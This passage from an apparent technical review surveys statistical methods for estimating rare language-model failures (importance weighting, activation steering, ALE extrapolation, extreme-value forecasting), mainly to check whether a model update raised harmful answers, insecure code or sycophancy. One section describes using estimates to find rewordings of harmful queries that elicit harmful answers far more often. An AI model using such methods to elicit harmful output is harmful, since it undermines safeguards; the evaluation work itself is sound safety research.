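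The variance of the importance-weighted estimate, where *P* is the deployment rate, is:

(1/*n*) [Σ *d*(*x*)² *p*(*x*)/*s*(*x*) − *P*²]

The variance is smallest when *s*(*x*) is proportional to *d*(*x*) × √*p*(*x*). In the two-group example, the risky prompts are 400 times as likely to fail as the ordinary ones, so the test should oversample them by a factor of about 20 relative to the ordinary prompts. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the ideal test contains only failing prompts and the variance is zero. Choosing prompts this way would require the developer to already know how likely each prompt is to fail, but a rough guess can still help a great deal.

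A bad guess can make the estimate very inaccurate, because *s*(*x*) is in the denominator of the weight. Suppose a kind of prompt makes up one in 100,000 messages, and a faulty risk score gives it a one in 100 million chance of selection. Its weight is then 1,000. If one such prompt turns up in a test of 10,000 responses and the model fails on it, that failure adds ten percentage points to the estimated rate. Usually none turns up, and the estimate is too low. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, point out that the variance can be infinite even when the sampling distribution is almost ideal, if its probabilities are too small in the wrong places.

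Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem on ordinary benchmarks in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. They used a small model's uncertainty to choose questions for testing a larger one. When they weighted each question separately, the estimates were no better than uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks, because the small model was often confident about questions that the larger one found hard. Sorting the questions into five groups and weighting the groups worked better, and saved 22.9% of the labels on average. Those benchmarks measure accuracy and contain many errors, so this saving is little evidence of what to expect for failures at one in 1,000, but weighting each question separately is unlikely to work better on rarer events.

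#### Effective sample size and the self-normalised form

Analysts often check for unstable weights by calculating Kish's effective sample size:

(Σ *w*ᵢ)²/Σ *w*ᵢ²

Kish's effective sample size equals *n* when the weights are equal and is much smaller when a few weights dominate. In the two-group test, each risky prompt has a weight of 0.02 and each ordinary one has a weight of 1.98, so the formula gives 1,000²/1,960, or 510. But the table shows that the test is as precise as 2,450 random responses for the old version, 11,300 for one of the new versions and 600 for the other. The formula uses only the weights and is accurate when outcomes are unrelated to them, but enrichment deliberately gives failures small weights. The formula is still useful for spotting a test that relies on a handful of prompts, but calculating the precision of a failure rate requires including the failures.

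A developer may know the sampling weights only up to a constant, for instance because a risk score sets the relative chances of selection and nobody has added up the scores for the whole log. The self-normalised estimate divides by the total weight instead of the number of responses:

Σ *w*ᵢ *y*ᵢ/Σ *w*ᵢ

Any constant factor in the weights cancels. The estimate can't exceed 100%, whereas the plain one can when a weight is very large. But it has a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. For rare failures and moderate weights, the two estimates are almost equally precise.

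### The same estimator in content moderation

Social media companies have to estimate a very similar quantity called prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking a rule. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. The system draws each item with probability proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the self-normalised formula removes the effect of the risk scores on the estimate.

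At Pinterest, adding the risk score while keeping the number of labels fixed raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Pinterest does not publish the absolute rates. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, it has 80% power to detect changes of 5% to 6.5% between one week's average and the next, far smaller than a fivefold rise, if the daily errors are independent.

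Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke a rule, to test how strongly the sample should favour risky items. Sampling by views multiplied by the score gave a confidence interval about 46% narrower than sampling by views alone, equivalent to making the sample about 3.4 times larger. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, although Kish's effective sample size fell to 8% of the number of labels. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the unsquared score.

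Making the simulated scores less accurate widened the interval by up to 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. The method's best property is that a poor risk score wastes labels but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the developer knows each item's chance of selection and that chance is never zero. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score to keep that chance above zero.

The system should apply fairly directly to language models. A developer would score recent conversations for risk, sample them by score, have both model versions respond, and weight the results. Because both versions answer the same prompts, the developer can still use the paired tests for representative samples, after adding weights.

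### Defensive mixing and the choice of allocation

Defensive mixing is a more systematic way to limit the weights. The developer draws a fraction α of the test from ordinary traffic and the rest from a distribution *h*(*x*) that favours risky prompts:

*s*(*x*) = α *d*(*x*) + (1 − α) *h*(*x*)

Since *s*(*x*) is never less than α *d*(*x*), no weight can exceed 1/α. If a tenth of the sample comes from ordinary traffic, the largest possible weight is 10. He and Owen show that when the failure rate is low, the variance of the weighted estimate is at most about 1/α times that of a representative sample of the same size. In the worst case, the estimate is about as precise as one based on the ordinary prompts alone.

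The two-group test is a mixture of this kind. About half the sample (α = 0.505) amounts to ordinary traffic, which caps the weights at 1.98. When the model got worse on ordinary prompts, the variance was 1.66 times that of a representative sample, within that limit.

Developers may have several enriched sets, such as one for harmful requests and another for deception about tools. He and Owen recommend taking a fixed number of prompts from each source, which can lower the variance and never raises it. Each prompt's weight should reflect its total chance of selection across all the sources, whichever one it came from. They also prove that, with suitable correction terms, the variance is no greater than if the developer had used only the responses from the single best source, so including a useless set wastes only the responses drawn from it.

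The best value of α depends on how much the developer trusts the risk score. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) derives a bound for when *h* is learned from data. One part of the bound grows as α gets smaller, in proportion to a measure of how badly *h* was learned, and the other grows as α gets larger. A developer with a well-tested risk score can therefore use a smaller share of ordinary traffic.

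Neyman allocation, the classical method for dividing a test among groups, makes *n*ₕ proportional to *W*ₕ × √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). In the example, the products are 0.0027 for risky prompts and 0.0140 for ordinary ones, so a test that best measures the old version's deployment rate takes 16% of its prompts from the risky group and 84% from the ordinary one. Even then, 1,000 responses measure the rate only about as precisely as 3,600 random ones. The gain would be about a hundredfold if all the failures came from the risky 1% of traffic, but a fifth of them occur on ordinary prompts, and enrichment doesn't make those easier to find.

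The twentyfold reduction in testing described at the start of this section therefore applies to detecting a change on the enriched set, not to estimating the deployment rate. A developer who only wants to know whether the model has become worse on risky prompts should test only those prompts. To estimate the deployment rate, they have to use most of their tests on prompts where the model will almost never fail.

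Neyman allocation also requires the failure rates that the test is meant to measure. Estimating them from a small pilot is risky when failures are rare. A pilot with 500 ordinary prompts would show no failures from the old version 90% of the time. The ordinary group's estimated variance would then be zero, and the formula would assign it no prompts in the main test. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) proves for two-group experiments with yes-or-no outcomes that a pilot of any finite size has some chance of showing zero variance in exactly one group. *TS-Neyman* (2026) reports that allocations based directly on sparse pilots can increase the mean squared error more than tenfold. Its method draws each group's variance at random from the values consistent with the data, so a group with no failures keeps getting some of the budget. On a set of online comments, it came within about 8% of the ideal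 allocation and beat an equal split by 7% to 14%.

A cruder remedy is to set a minimum for each group's assumed variability. Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to an estimated standard deviation that can't exceed 0.5, so no group is sampled at more than 1.67 times the rate of another. This is safe but rules out most of the benefit of enrichment for rare failures. For a model update, it seems better to make the ordinary group large enough to detect the smallest increase the developer is unwilling to miss, and to use the rest of the sample for risky prompts.

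### Learning where the failures are

Testers can also use the model's own failures to guide sampling. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried this on school maths problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999% correct). They turned nine problems into templates whose names and numbers could vary, giving roughly 100,000 versions of each, and tested three fairly small models. A model answered each version several times, and the majority answer counted.

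Failures clustered heavily. One template is a question about how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 82% of the failures on this template occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, one of 31 possible values.

The researchers used the cross-entropy method to find such clusters automatically:

1. Draw a batch of problems with every value of every variable equally likely.
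2. Pick out the problems that the model got wrong, and count how often each value appears among them, using importance weights to correct for any earlier changes to the sampling.
3. Shift the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those frequencies, then draw a new batch. Do this ten times in all.
4. Mix the final distribution with between 10% and 50% uniform sampling, and estimate the failure rate with importance weights.

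The best result was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where the method needed 156 times fewer problems than uniform sampling for an equally narrow 99% confidence interval, even counting the problems used for learning. But across the 52 published combinations of model, template and number of votes with 10% uniform sampling, the median saving was just under threefold. Only six savings exceeded tenfold, and three were zero or slightly negative. These figures somewhat overstate the savings a developer could expect, because the researchers tried many batch sizes and reported the most efficient, which a developer couldn't identify in advance.

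The savings tended to grow as failures became rarer and more concentrated. On the template with the 156-fold saving, there was almost no saving with four votes per problem, a 2.75-fold saving with eight, and the full 156-fold saving with 16. Voting removes accidental errors and leaves the problems that a model consistently gets wrong. Users of a chatbot usually get one response, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well without voting. If violations occur by chance on almost any prompt, the method has no pattern to learn.

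The method also can't start until a batch contains some failures, because a batch with none leaves the sampling probabilities unchanged. The researchers left out nine combinations of model and template that produced no failures in 100,000 problems. Among the rest, the lowest estimated failure rate was 0.017%, or 17 in 100,000, which is well above the one in 100,000 that the paper's title suggests. The study does show that the method can distinguish models that score similarly on an ordinary benchmark. On one template with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%.

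The importance weights for a maths template are also exact, unlike those for real traffic, because the template's creators decide how often each problem occurs.

### Where weighting back fails

#### Unknown traffic shares

If the risky prompts in the example are 2% of traffic instead of 1%, the old version's deployment rate is 1.8 per 1,000 instead of 1.0. Testing more responses can't correct this error. When the update makes the model worse on risky prompts, the ratio of the new version's rate to the old version's changes much less, from 5.0 to 5.5. Uncertainty about each prompt type's share of traffic therefore affects a comparison of two versions less than it affects an estimate of how many users will encounter a failure.

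A developer with access to logs can measure the shares with fairly little compute, because running a classifier on messages doesn't require new responses from either version. If the classifier marks 100 of 10,000 random messages as risky, the estimated share is 1%, with a margin of about 0.2 percentage points either way. The classifier can be wrong about which prompts are dangerous without biasing the final estimate. Its output defines the groups, so its mistakes move some failures into the ordinary group, which makes the estimate less precise. However, the shares drift, and outsiders usually can't measure them.

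#### Prompts with no counterpart in real use

A prompt written to cause failures has no known share of traffic, and its exact wording may never occur in real use, which would make its proper weight zero. The usual solution is to treat the prompt as representing a kind of request, such as "requests for help with fraud", and give it that kind's share of traffic. This assumes that written prompts cause failures as often as real ones of the same kind. If written prompts cause failures 16% of the time and real ones 8%, the group's estimated contribution to the overall failure rate is twice what it should be, however large the test. Whether results on written prompts follow results in real use at all is a separate empirical question.

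A developer who selects risky prompts from real conversations knows the chance of selecting each one, and so can weight the results back to real use. But past conversations lack new kinds of attack, and testing for these is one of the main reasons to write prompts by hand. An honest report would give the results on handwritten prompts separately, without converting them into a deployment rate.

#### Failures outside the sampled region

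If a test can never draw a certain kind of prompt, its estimate leaves out every failure on that kind. The omission won't show in the results, because the weights will look normal and the interval will be narrow. Defensive mixing gives every real prompt some chance of selection, which makes the estimate correct on average over many tests. But any single test will still usually miss a failure that is both rare and unexpected.

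Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how well a search for failing inputs can estimate the rate of a rare output when the input distribution is known exactly. The outputs were particular words that small language models produced on random text, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, as measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, fewer than random sampling would need on average to produce the word once. Importance sampling, which used the model's gradients to search for inputs that produced the word, did better than random sampling and methods that extrapolate from the model's internal state, but its estimate is zero if the search finds no such input.

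Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this happened often for the rarest words. When a targeted search finds no failures, the result supports no tighter bound on the deployment rate than the zero-event bound from whatever representative traffic the test included. A zero is easy to misread as strong evidence of safety because the search was trying to find failures.

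Assurance companies that test physical systems accept such conditional claims. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes tests of a simulated cruise control and a simulated drone. The tests search for the boundary of safe operation, sample heavily near it, mix in normal operation, and calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. DNV says the bound holds only if the simulator is realistic and the assumed operating conditions are right, and it wants those assumptions stated so that others can challenge them. A developer who weights results back to real use would have to state the traffic shares, the source of the prompts and the number of ordinary responses.

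If a model fails once in 1,000 responses, a developer can practically test for changes both on risky prompts and on everything else. Adding 140 risky prompts to a representative test of 3,100 makes it less than 5% larger and gives early warning of failures where they are most likely. At one failure in 100,000, the representative test would need about 300,000 responses. A developer who can't collect that many can still measure the change on risky prompts, but can only bound the failure rate on everything else.

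## The case for amplifying failures and calculating back

Enriched test sets help little when failures occur on ordinary prompts. A developer can instead amplify the failures, by altering the model or its sampling until they are common enough to count, and then calculate the original model's failure rate. The argument for this approach is that developers have access to the model's token probabilities as well as its responses. These probabilities give the exact chance that the model would write any given response, even one it has never written, and a test that only counts failures ignores them.

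### Weighting responses instead of prompts

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a given prompt, let *m*(*y*) be the probability that the model being measured writes response *y*, and let *q*(*y*) be the probability that an altered version writes it. The developer samples *n* responses from the altered version, has a judge label them, and gives each failure the weight *m*(*y*)/*q*(*y*):

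estimated rate = (1/*n*) Σ [*m*(*y*ᵢ)/*q*(*y*ᵢ)] *f*(*y*ᵢ)

Here *f*(*y*) is 1 if the response is a failure and 0 otherwise. As with weighted prompts, the *q*(*y*) cancels in the expected value. This leaves Σ *m*(*y*) *f*(*y*), the total probability of all failing responses, which is the prompt-level failure probability. The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered version can write every failing response that the original can. These weights are more trustworthy than prompt weights because both probabilities come directly from the models, whereas a prompt's weight depends on an estimate of its share of traffic.

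Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a refusal and one harmful answer, and the model gives the harmful answer one time in 10,000. An altered version gives it 20% of the time, so each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 responses, the altered version should give about 100 harmful answers, which makes the estimate 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, the correct rate. The typical error is about 9% of that rate. Sampling the original model directly would need about 1.25 million responses to be as precise.

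The developer has to sample failures because they have too many possible wordings to add up all their probabilities. If only one answer were harmful, the developer could read its probability directly from the model. The best altered version would always fail, and would produce each failing response in the same proportion as the original does. Every weight would then equal the original's failure rate, and the estimate would have no sampling error. An altered version that fails often but in different ways from the original can be nearly useless for estimating that rate.

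The developer can use the same batch of responses for both versions of a model, because they only need to calculate each response's probability under each version. In principle, the developer can also draw a new prompt from real traffic for each response, so that the average estimates the deployment rate.

### A steered version as the source of failures

Angell and colleagues create the altered version with activation steering, which shifts a model's internal state as it writes. Stronger steering produces more failures, but it also moves the altered version further from the original, which makes the weights more uneven.

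The researchers limit this in two ways. At every token, they can mix the steered version's probabilities with the original's, so that any response the original could write remains possible. They can also let the original finish a response that the steered version began. The later tokens then have the same probability in the numerator and denominator of the weight, so they cancel out.

Mixing at every token gives weaker protection than defensive mixing of prompts. If half of each token's probability comes from the original version, the weight for one token can't exceed 2, but the weight for a 20-token response can reach 2^20, or about a million. Choosing one of the two versions at random for each whole response, and calculating the weight from their combined probability, would cap the response's weight at 2.

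Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method on a trial batch to choose how strongly to steer and how much to mix. They look for the settings that give the highest probability to the batch's failures, weighting each failure by how likely the original model is to write it. For the StrongREJECT queries, they chose the settings using a tenth of the queries and used the same settings for the full set.

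They then compared estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per query with a direct count from 10,000 ordinary responses, and most of the estimates agreed. Overall, they report that weighting matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate failure probabilities near one in 10,000. At that rate, a direct count of 500 responses would find no failures 95% of the time. The method also worked on harmless but leading questions. It helped more with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) than with invented facts, which were more common.

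The direct counts are a weak check on the estimates at the lowest rates. When the true rate is one failure in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 contains one failure on average, and a count of one gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 failures per 10,000. The comparison also leaves out queries with a direct count of zero, so it provides little evidence about overestimates when the true rate is very low.

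Some published estimates are far too low to confirm by counting failures. For one query to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is five in a trillion. That estimate may be right, but the steered version may also have failed in ways that Phi-4 almost never does, and not in the ways that Phi-4 does.

A test of how well the estimates rank wordings by risk is more reassuring. Angell and colleagues used their estimates to pick the most dangerous of 25 rewordings of each query, then sampled 100 ordinary responses to it. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 61% of the reworded queries, compared with 11% of the originals. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%. The estimates were therefore good enough to find riskier wordings that a small test of the originals would have missed.

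### A path from one version to the other

Steering requires examples of the failure to find a direction that makes it more common. ALE (Amplify, Locate, Estimate), the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, instead gets its direction from the fine-tuning update. If fine-tuning made a failure rarer, reversing its change to the token probabilities should make the failure more common.

#### Amplify

For each possible next token *u*, let δ(*u*) be the logarithm of its probability in the base model minus the logarithm of its probability in the fine-tuned one. ALE defines a family of models along a path, with position *c*:

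log *p*_*c*(*u*) = log *p*_base(*u*) + *c* × δ(*u*) − log *Z*

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. At *c* = −1 the formula gives the fine-tuned model, and at *c* = 0 the base model. Positive values of *c* continue past the base model, away from the fine-tuned one. The system only has to run both models and combine their probabilities at each token, so no further training is necessary.

Suppose a coding model has to choose between a secure and an insecure token. The odds of the insecure token are 1 to 10,000 in the fine-tuned model and 1 to 1,000 in the base model. Each further step in that direction multiplies the odds by ten, so they are 1 to 100 at *c* = 1, 1 to 10 at *c* = 2, and 1 to 1 at *c* = 3. If an update makes failures more common instead, the developer reverses the direction and continues past the new version.

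#### Estimate

The developer picks one position on the path, samples responses there and labels them to find the failure rate at that position. To calculate back, the developer also needs the slope, which is how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes along the path.

ALE gets the slope from the same failures. Each response has a score, which is the rate at which the logarithm of its probability rises as *c* increases. To calculate it, ALE takes δ for each token in the response, subtracts the average δ over all the tokens the model might have chosen at that point, and adds up the results. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, so the slope of its logarithm is the average of their scores, weighted by how often each response occurs. Sampled failures already occur with the right frequencies, so their plain average score estimates the slope. The estimated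 rate at another position *b* is then:

rate at *b* = rate at *c* × e^(slope × (*b* − *c*))

In the two-token example, the slope is ln 10 × (1 − failure rate), so it flattens as failures take over. This makes the choice of position very important:

| Position | Failure rate there | Slope | Estimated rate, fine-tuned model (true: 1.0 per 10,000) | Estimated ratio, base to fine-tuned (true: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
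| *c* = 1 | 1.0% | 2.28 | 1.04 per 10,000 | 9.8 |
| *c* = 2 | 9.1% | 2.09 | 1.7 per 10,000 | 8.1 |
| *c* = 3 | 50% | 1.15 | 50 per 10,000 | 3.2 |

At *c* = 1, the extrapolation is almost exact, but 1,000 responses would contain only about ten failures. At *c* = 3, they would contain plenty of failures, but the estimated rate is 50 times too high.

The ratio between the base and fine-tuned models is e^slope, because they are one step apart. The failure count at the measuring position cancels out, so errors in that count don't affect the comparison of the two models.

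#### Locate

The best position is therefore the one with the most failures where the line is still straight. Labelling responses at many positions to find it would use up much of the saving, so ALE searches without labels. At each position, it samples responses from the altered model and uses them to measure how far that model has moved from the base model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the altered model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the altered model to its probability under the base model.

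The divergence carries some information about failures. If amplification only made failures more common, then once every response failed, the divergence would level off at −ln(base failure rate), or 6.9 for a base rate of one in 1,000. ALE treats the observed plateau as if it were exactly this value and converts the divergence at each position into a rough failure rate. It then finds the last stretch where the logarithm of this rough rate rises in a straight line and measures at its far end. The rough rates can be quite wrong without harming the estimate, since ALE uses them only to choose where to measure.

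### How accurate the extrapolation is

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE, with 1,024 labelled responses at each measuring position, on 41 failure rates that they could also count directly. The rates all came from fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, and the lowest was roughly one in 100,000. Of the 41, 29 were for single expressions of code and 12 were for whole functions from CWEval, a public benchmark that runs the code to see whether it is secure. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41 rates. Its median error was a factor of 1.36 for the expressions and 1.39 for the functions.

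ALE reduces the need for labels more than the need for computing. In the tests on expressions, each case took about 2,600 unlabelled responses in addition to the 1,024 labelled ones. But labels may cost more than computing if people have to provide them, and the method still works moderately well with few labels. With 64 labelled responses per case, 35 of 49 estimates for expressions were within a factor of three. Direct samples of 1,024 responses contained no failures for 30 of the same 49 targets.

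The tests also confirmed that the measuring position matters. Moving it one step further along the path, where failures were more common, left only six of 35 estimates within a factor of three. In one CWEval task, 698 of 1,024 responses failed at the chosen position, and the method would have overestimated the two rates by factors of 11 and 71. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half the responses fail, but the researchers added this rule after seeing the direct counts for that task. A separate run on expressions, with a stricter rule for choosing the position, gave more independent support. It produced estimates for 30 of 35 targets, all within a factor of three.

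An earlier method by Pernice and Aranguri, published in May 2026, labels responses at several positions between a model and a less safe variant, fits a straight line to the logarithms of the failure rates, and extends the line. Reichherzer and colleagues compared this method with ALE, using equal numbers of labels. On 32 targets, the earlier method had a median error of 2.11 with four positions of 256 responses each, and ALE had a median error of 1.35 with a single position. Four failure counts from neighbouring positions give an imprecise slope, because a small error in any of them tilts the line. But they give some indication of whether the trend is straight, which a slope measured at one position can't. The comparison comes from ALE's own developers, who also chose the spacing of the four positions.

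### Failures that the altered model never writes

Amplification can produce a badly wrong estimate when the altered model fails often but not in the same ways as the original. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 responses, with harmful answer A making up a fifth of the failures and harmful answer B the rest. The altered version writes A 20% of the time and B only once in 100,000 responses. A batch of 500 responses will contain about 100 failures, almost certainly all A, and the estimate will be one in 50,000, a fifth of the true rate. The interval will be misleadingly narrow because the batch contains so many failures. In about one batch in 200, an answer B will appear. It gets a weight of 8 because the original writes it eight times as often as the altered version, and this raises the estimate to roughly 160 times the true rate.

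On one CWEval task that closely resembles this example, the fine-tuned model failed 21 times in about 175,000 direct responses. The amplified batch contained 309 failures in 1,024 responses, but none of the 21 programs that failed in the direct count was among them. The importance-sampling estimate from that batch was 77 times too low, and even the upper end of its 95% interval was 50 times too low.

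ALE's extrapolated estimate for the same rate was only 1.31 times too high. Extrapolation doesn't need the altered model to reproduce the original's failures, but it needs the logarithm of the failure rate to follow a straight line all the way back to the original model. When one kind of failure replaces another along the path, the sample doesn't show whether the line stays straight.

Another CWEval task suggests that such successes can be partly luck. Fine-tuning taught the model to load files with a secure function, and reversing the fine-tuning brought back the insecure one. But every failure found by direct counting in the later versions used the secure function and failed the security test because it didn't catch an error. ALE's estimate was 0.86 times the direct count for one of these versions, but only about an eighth of the direct count for a version trained for one step longer. The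 importance-sampling estimates for that version were even lower.

Making failures even more common doesn't solve the problem. Reichherzer and colleagues moved the sampling position two steps beyond ALE's choice, and importance sampling still came within a factor of three for all 35 targets. After a third step, the median error was only 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At the previous step, a single response had supplied 99.1% of the estimate for that target, and it didn't appear in the new batch.

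Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They try to prevent it by training the altered model's weights to make the event more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty changes during training in response to the effective sample size.

The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events, using GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion. Some events were as rare as one in a billion, but the researchers could establish their probabilities independently for reference. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even when training was counted. After training on GPT-2, 128 samples gave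 an estimate accurate to within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs, on average across events of that rarity. That is good accuracy for such rare events, but not enough to detect a fivefold change.

However, effective sample size can't reveal a kind of failure that is missing from the sample. A developer could reduce this risk by using several altered models that fail in different ways, but agreement between their results wouldn't prove that the samples included every kind of failure.

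Dorman and colleagues sample whole responses, weighted towards high scores, without building an altered model. They repeatedly change part of a response and decide whether to keep the change. When Yang and colleagues ran this method on their own events, it produced no examples of those with probabilities below about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the small changes, which rarely lead to a failure that looks very different from the current response.

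### Estimating a failure without finding one

Low-probability estimation is the problem of estimating the probability of an output that ordinary testing would never produce. Wu and Hilton introduced the problem for language models, building on a 2019 study of image classifiers by Webb and colleagues. The language models they tested always output the most probable token, so all the randomness came from the input. They studied the problem because a catastrophic failure may be unacceptable even once in a long deployment, and because an input that is rare in training may become common later, especially if an adversary chooses it.

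Importance sampling has to find at least one failing input, which is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for which nobody can feasibly find a matching input. You can still easily estimate the probability of a particular code by treating the outputs as random.

They therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which examines the model's internal states on ordinary inputs and estimates how often such states would fall in the region that produces the rare output. One version splits each observed state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 real states give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. It did worse than importance sampling on models with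 one, two and four layers, but better than direct sampling.

Parulekar and Liu show that the ranking of such methods depends on how one scores the errors. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability *p* and an estimate *p̂* is:

*p*/*p̂* − ln(*p*/*p̂*) − 1

This loss penalises underestimates much more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which search-based methods often give. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them, but fitting the adjustment requires the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

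They also introduce a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a one in a million chance can be split into six steps that each have a one in ten chance. This method was less biased than recombining states. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, it scored better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could score better because it tends to overestimate.

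A regulator who wants a cautious limit on a failure rate may prefer a method that tends to overestimate. For a developer comparing two versions, how much the error varies from case to case matters more, because a bias that multiplies both estimates by the same factor cancels out of the rate ratio. Parulekar and Liu found less of this variation in the methods that overestimate, so the more biased method might be better for checking an update. Nobody seems to have tested this on two versions of a model.

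### Forecasting from the worst prompts

ALE and the approach of Angell and colleagues were both tested on one prompt at a time, but a deployed model receives many different prompts, and a few may account for most of the risk. Jones and colleagues estimate the failure probabilities of a small set of prompts and use the highest ones to forecast the highest failure probability in a much larger set.

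Jones and colleagues convert each prompt-level failure probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow one of three patterns. They assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the score that only one prompt in *n* should exceed.

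This means that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the worst failure probability shrinks in magnitude by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10^−6, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase gives 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, or failure probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts that determine the line. If the worst of the 1,000 had a failure probability of 3 × 10^−5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would drop from 1.7% to 0.27%.

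Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over up to three orders of magnitude, mainly with Claude models from 2024 and machine-written requests for hazardous information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the full range of settings, the average error was larger, about a factor of 50. Forecasts of the share of prompts with failure probabilities above a threshold were off by an average factor of six or seven. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had errors of at least a factor of 2,000 on that measure.

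Most of these tests used the probability of one prewritten harmful answer, or of a keyword in it, as a substitute for the probability of any failure. Calculating that probability requires no sampling, but a prompt might produce harmful answers with many other wordings. In a smaller test that sampled real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimates for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The range was narrower in this test, since the highest probabilities were large enough to measure with a few hundred responses per prompt.

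Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the substitute with their importance-sampling estimates. They estimated failure probabilities for 7,725 rewordings of the StrongREJECT queries, used 30% of them to forecast the rest, and report a close match. They calculated the forecast from the share of tested prompts below a given danger level, rather than by extending a line. If that share is *F*, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds the level is 1 − *F*^*n*. With 1% of prompts above the level, that chance is 63% for 100 new prompts. This method doesn't require assuming a shape for the distribution, but it can't forecast a level of danger that no tested prompt has reached.

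In both studies, the tested prompts and the new ones came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that users may adapt to a model or put it to new uses, which would undermine the forecast. Their method is better for judging whether a first failure is likely at a given scale than for comparing two versions, because its typical errors are larger than the changes most updates cause.

### Comparing two versions with amplified estimates

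An estimate within a factor of three is very useful to a developer who otherwise knows only that a failure rate is below one in 1,000, but it is much less useful for detecting a fivefold change. A fivefold rise can look like a fall if the old version's estimate is three times too high and the new version's is three times too low.

Most errors are smaller than that. On single expressions, ALE's estimates varied around the direct counts with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 1.78. If a developer estimated two versions separately with errors of that size, and the true rate rose fivefold, the estimated ratio would fall between about 1 and 25 in 95% of cases. (This range is slightly too wide, because some of the variation comes from the direct counts.) A fivefold change is therefore close to the smallest that two separate estimates could reliably detect.

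ALE's estimates aren't separate, though, since both come from one batch and any shared error cancels. The published results for CWEval include both versions for five tasks. Dividing the estimated rate for the earlier version by that for the later one gives the reduction that ALE would have reported:

| Task | Reduction by direct count | Reduction by ALE | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking login tokens | 13-fold | 11-fold | 1.1 |
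| Encryption starting value | 33-fold | 125-fold | 3.8 |
| Loading data files | 43-fold | 73-fold | 1.7 |
| Size of signing key | 80-fold | 52-fold | 1.5 |
| Search patterns from users | 150-fold | 92-fold | 1.6 |

ALE correctly found a large improvement in all five cases. In four of them, its error was small enough to distinguish a fivefold change from no change. In the fifth, the error was too large for that, and random variation in the direct counts can't explain it. All five changes were also much larger than fivefold, because the fine-tuning targeted the failure directly.

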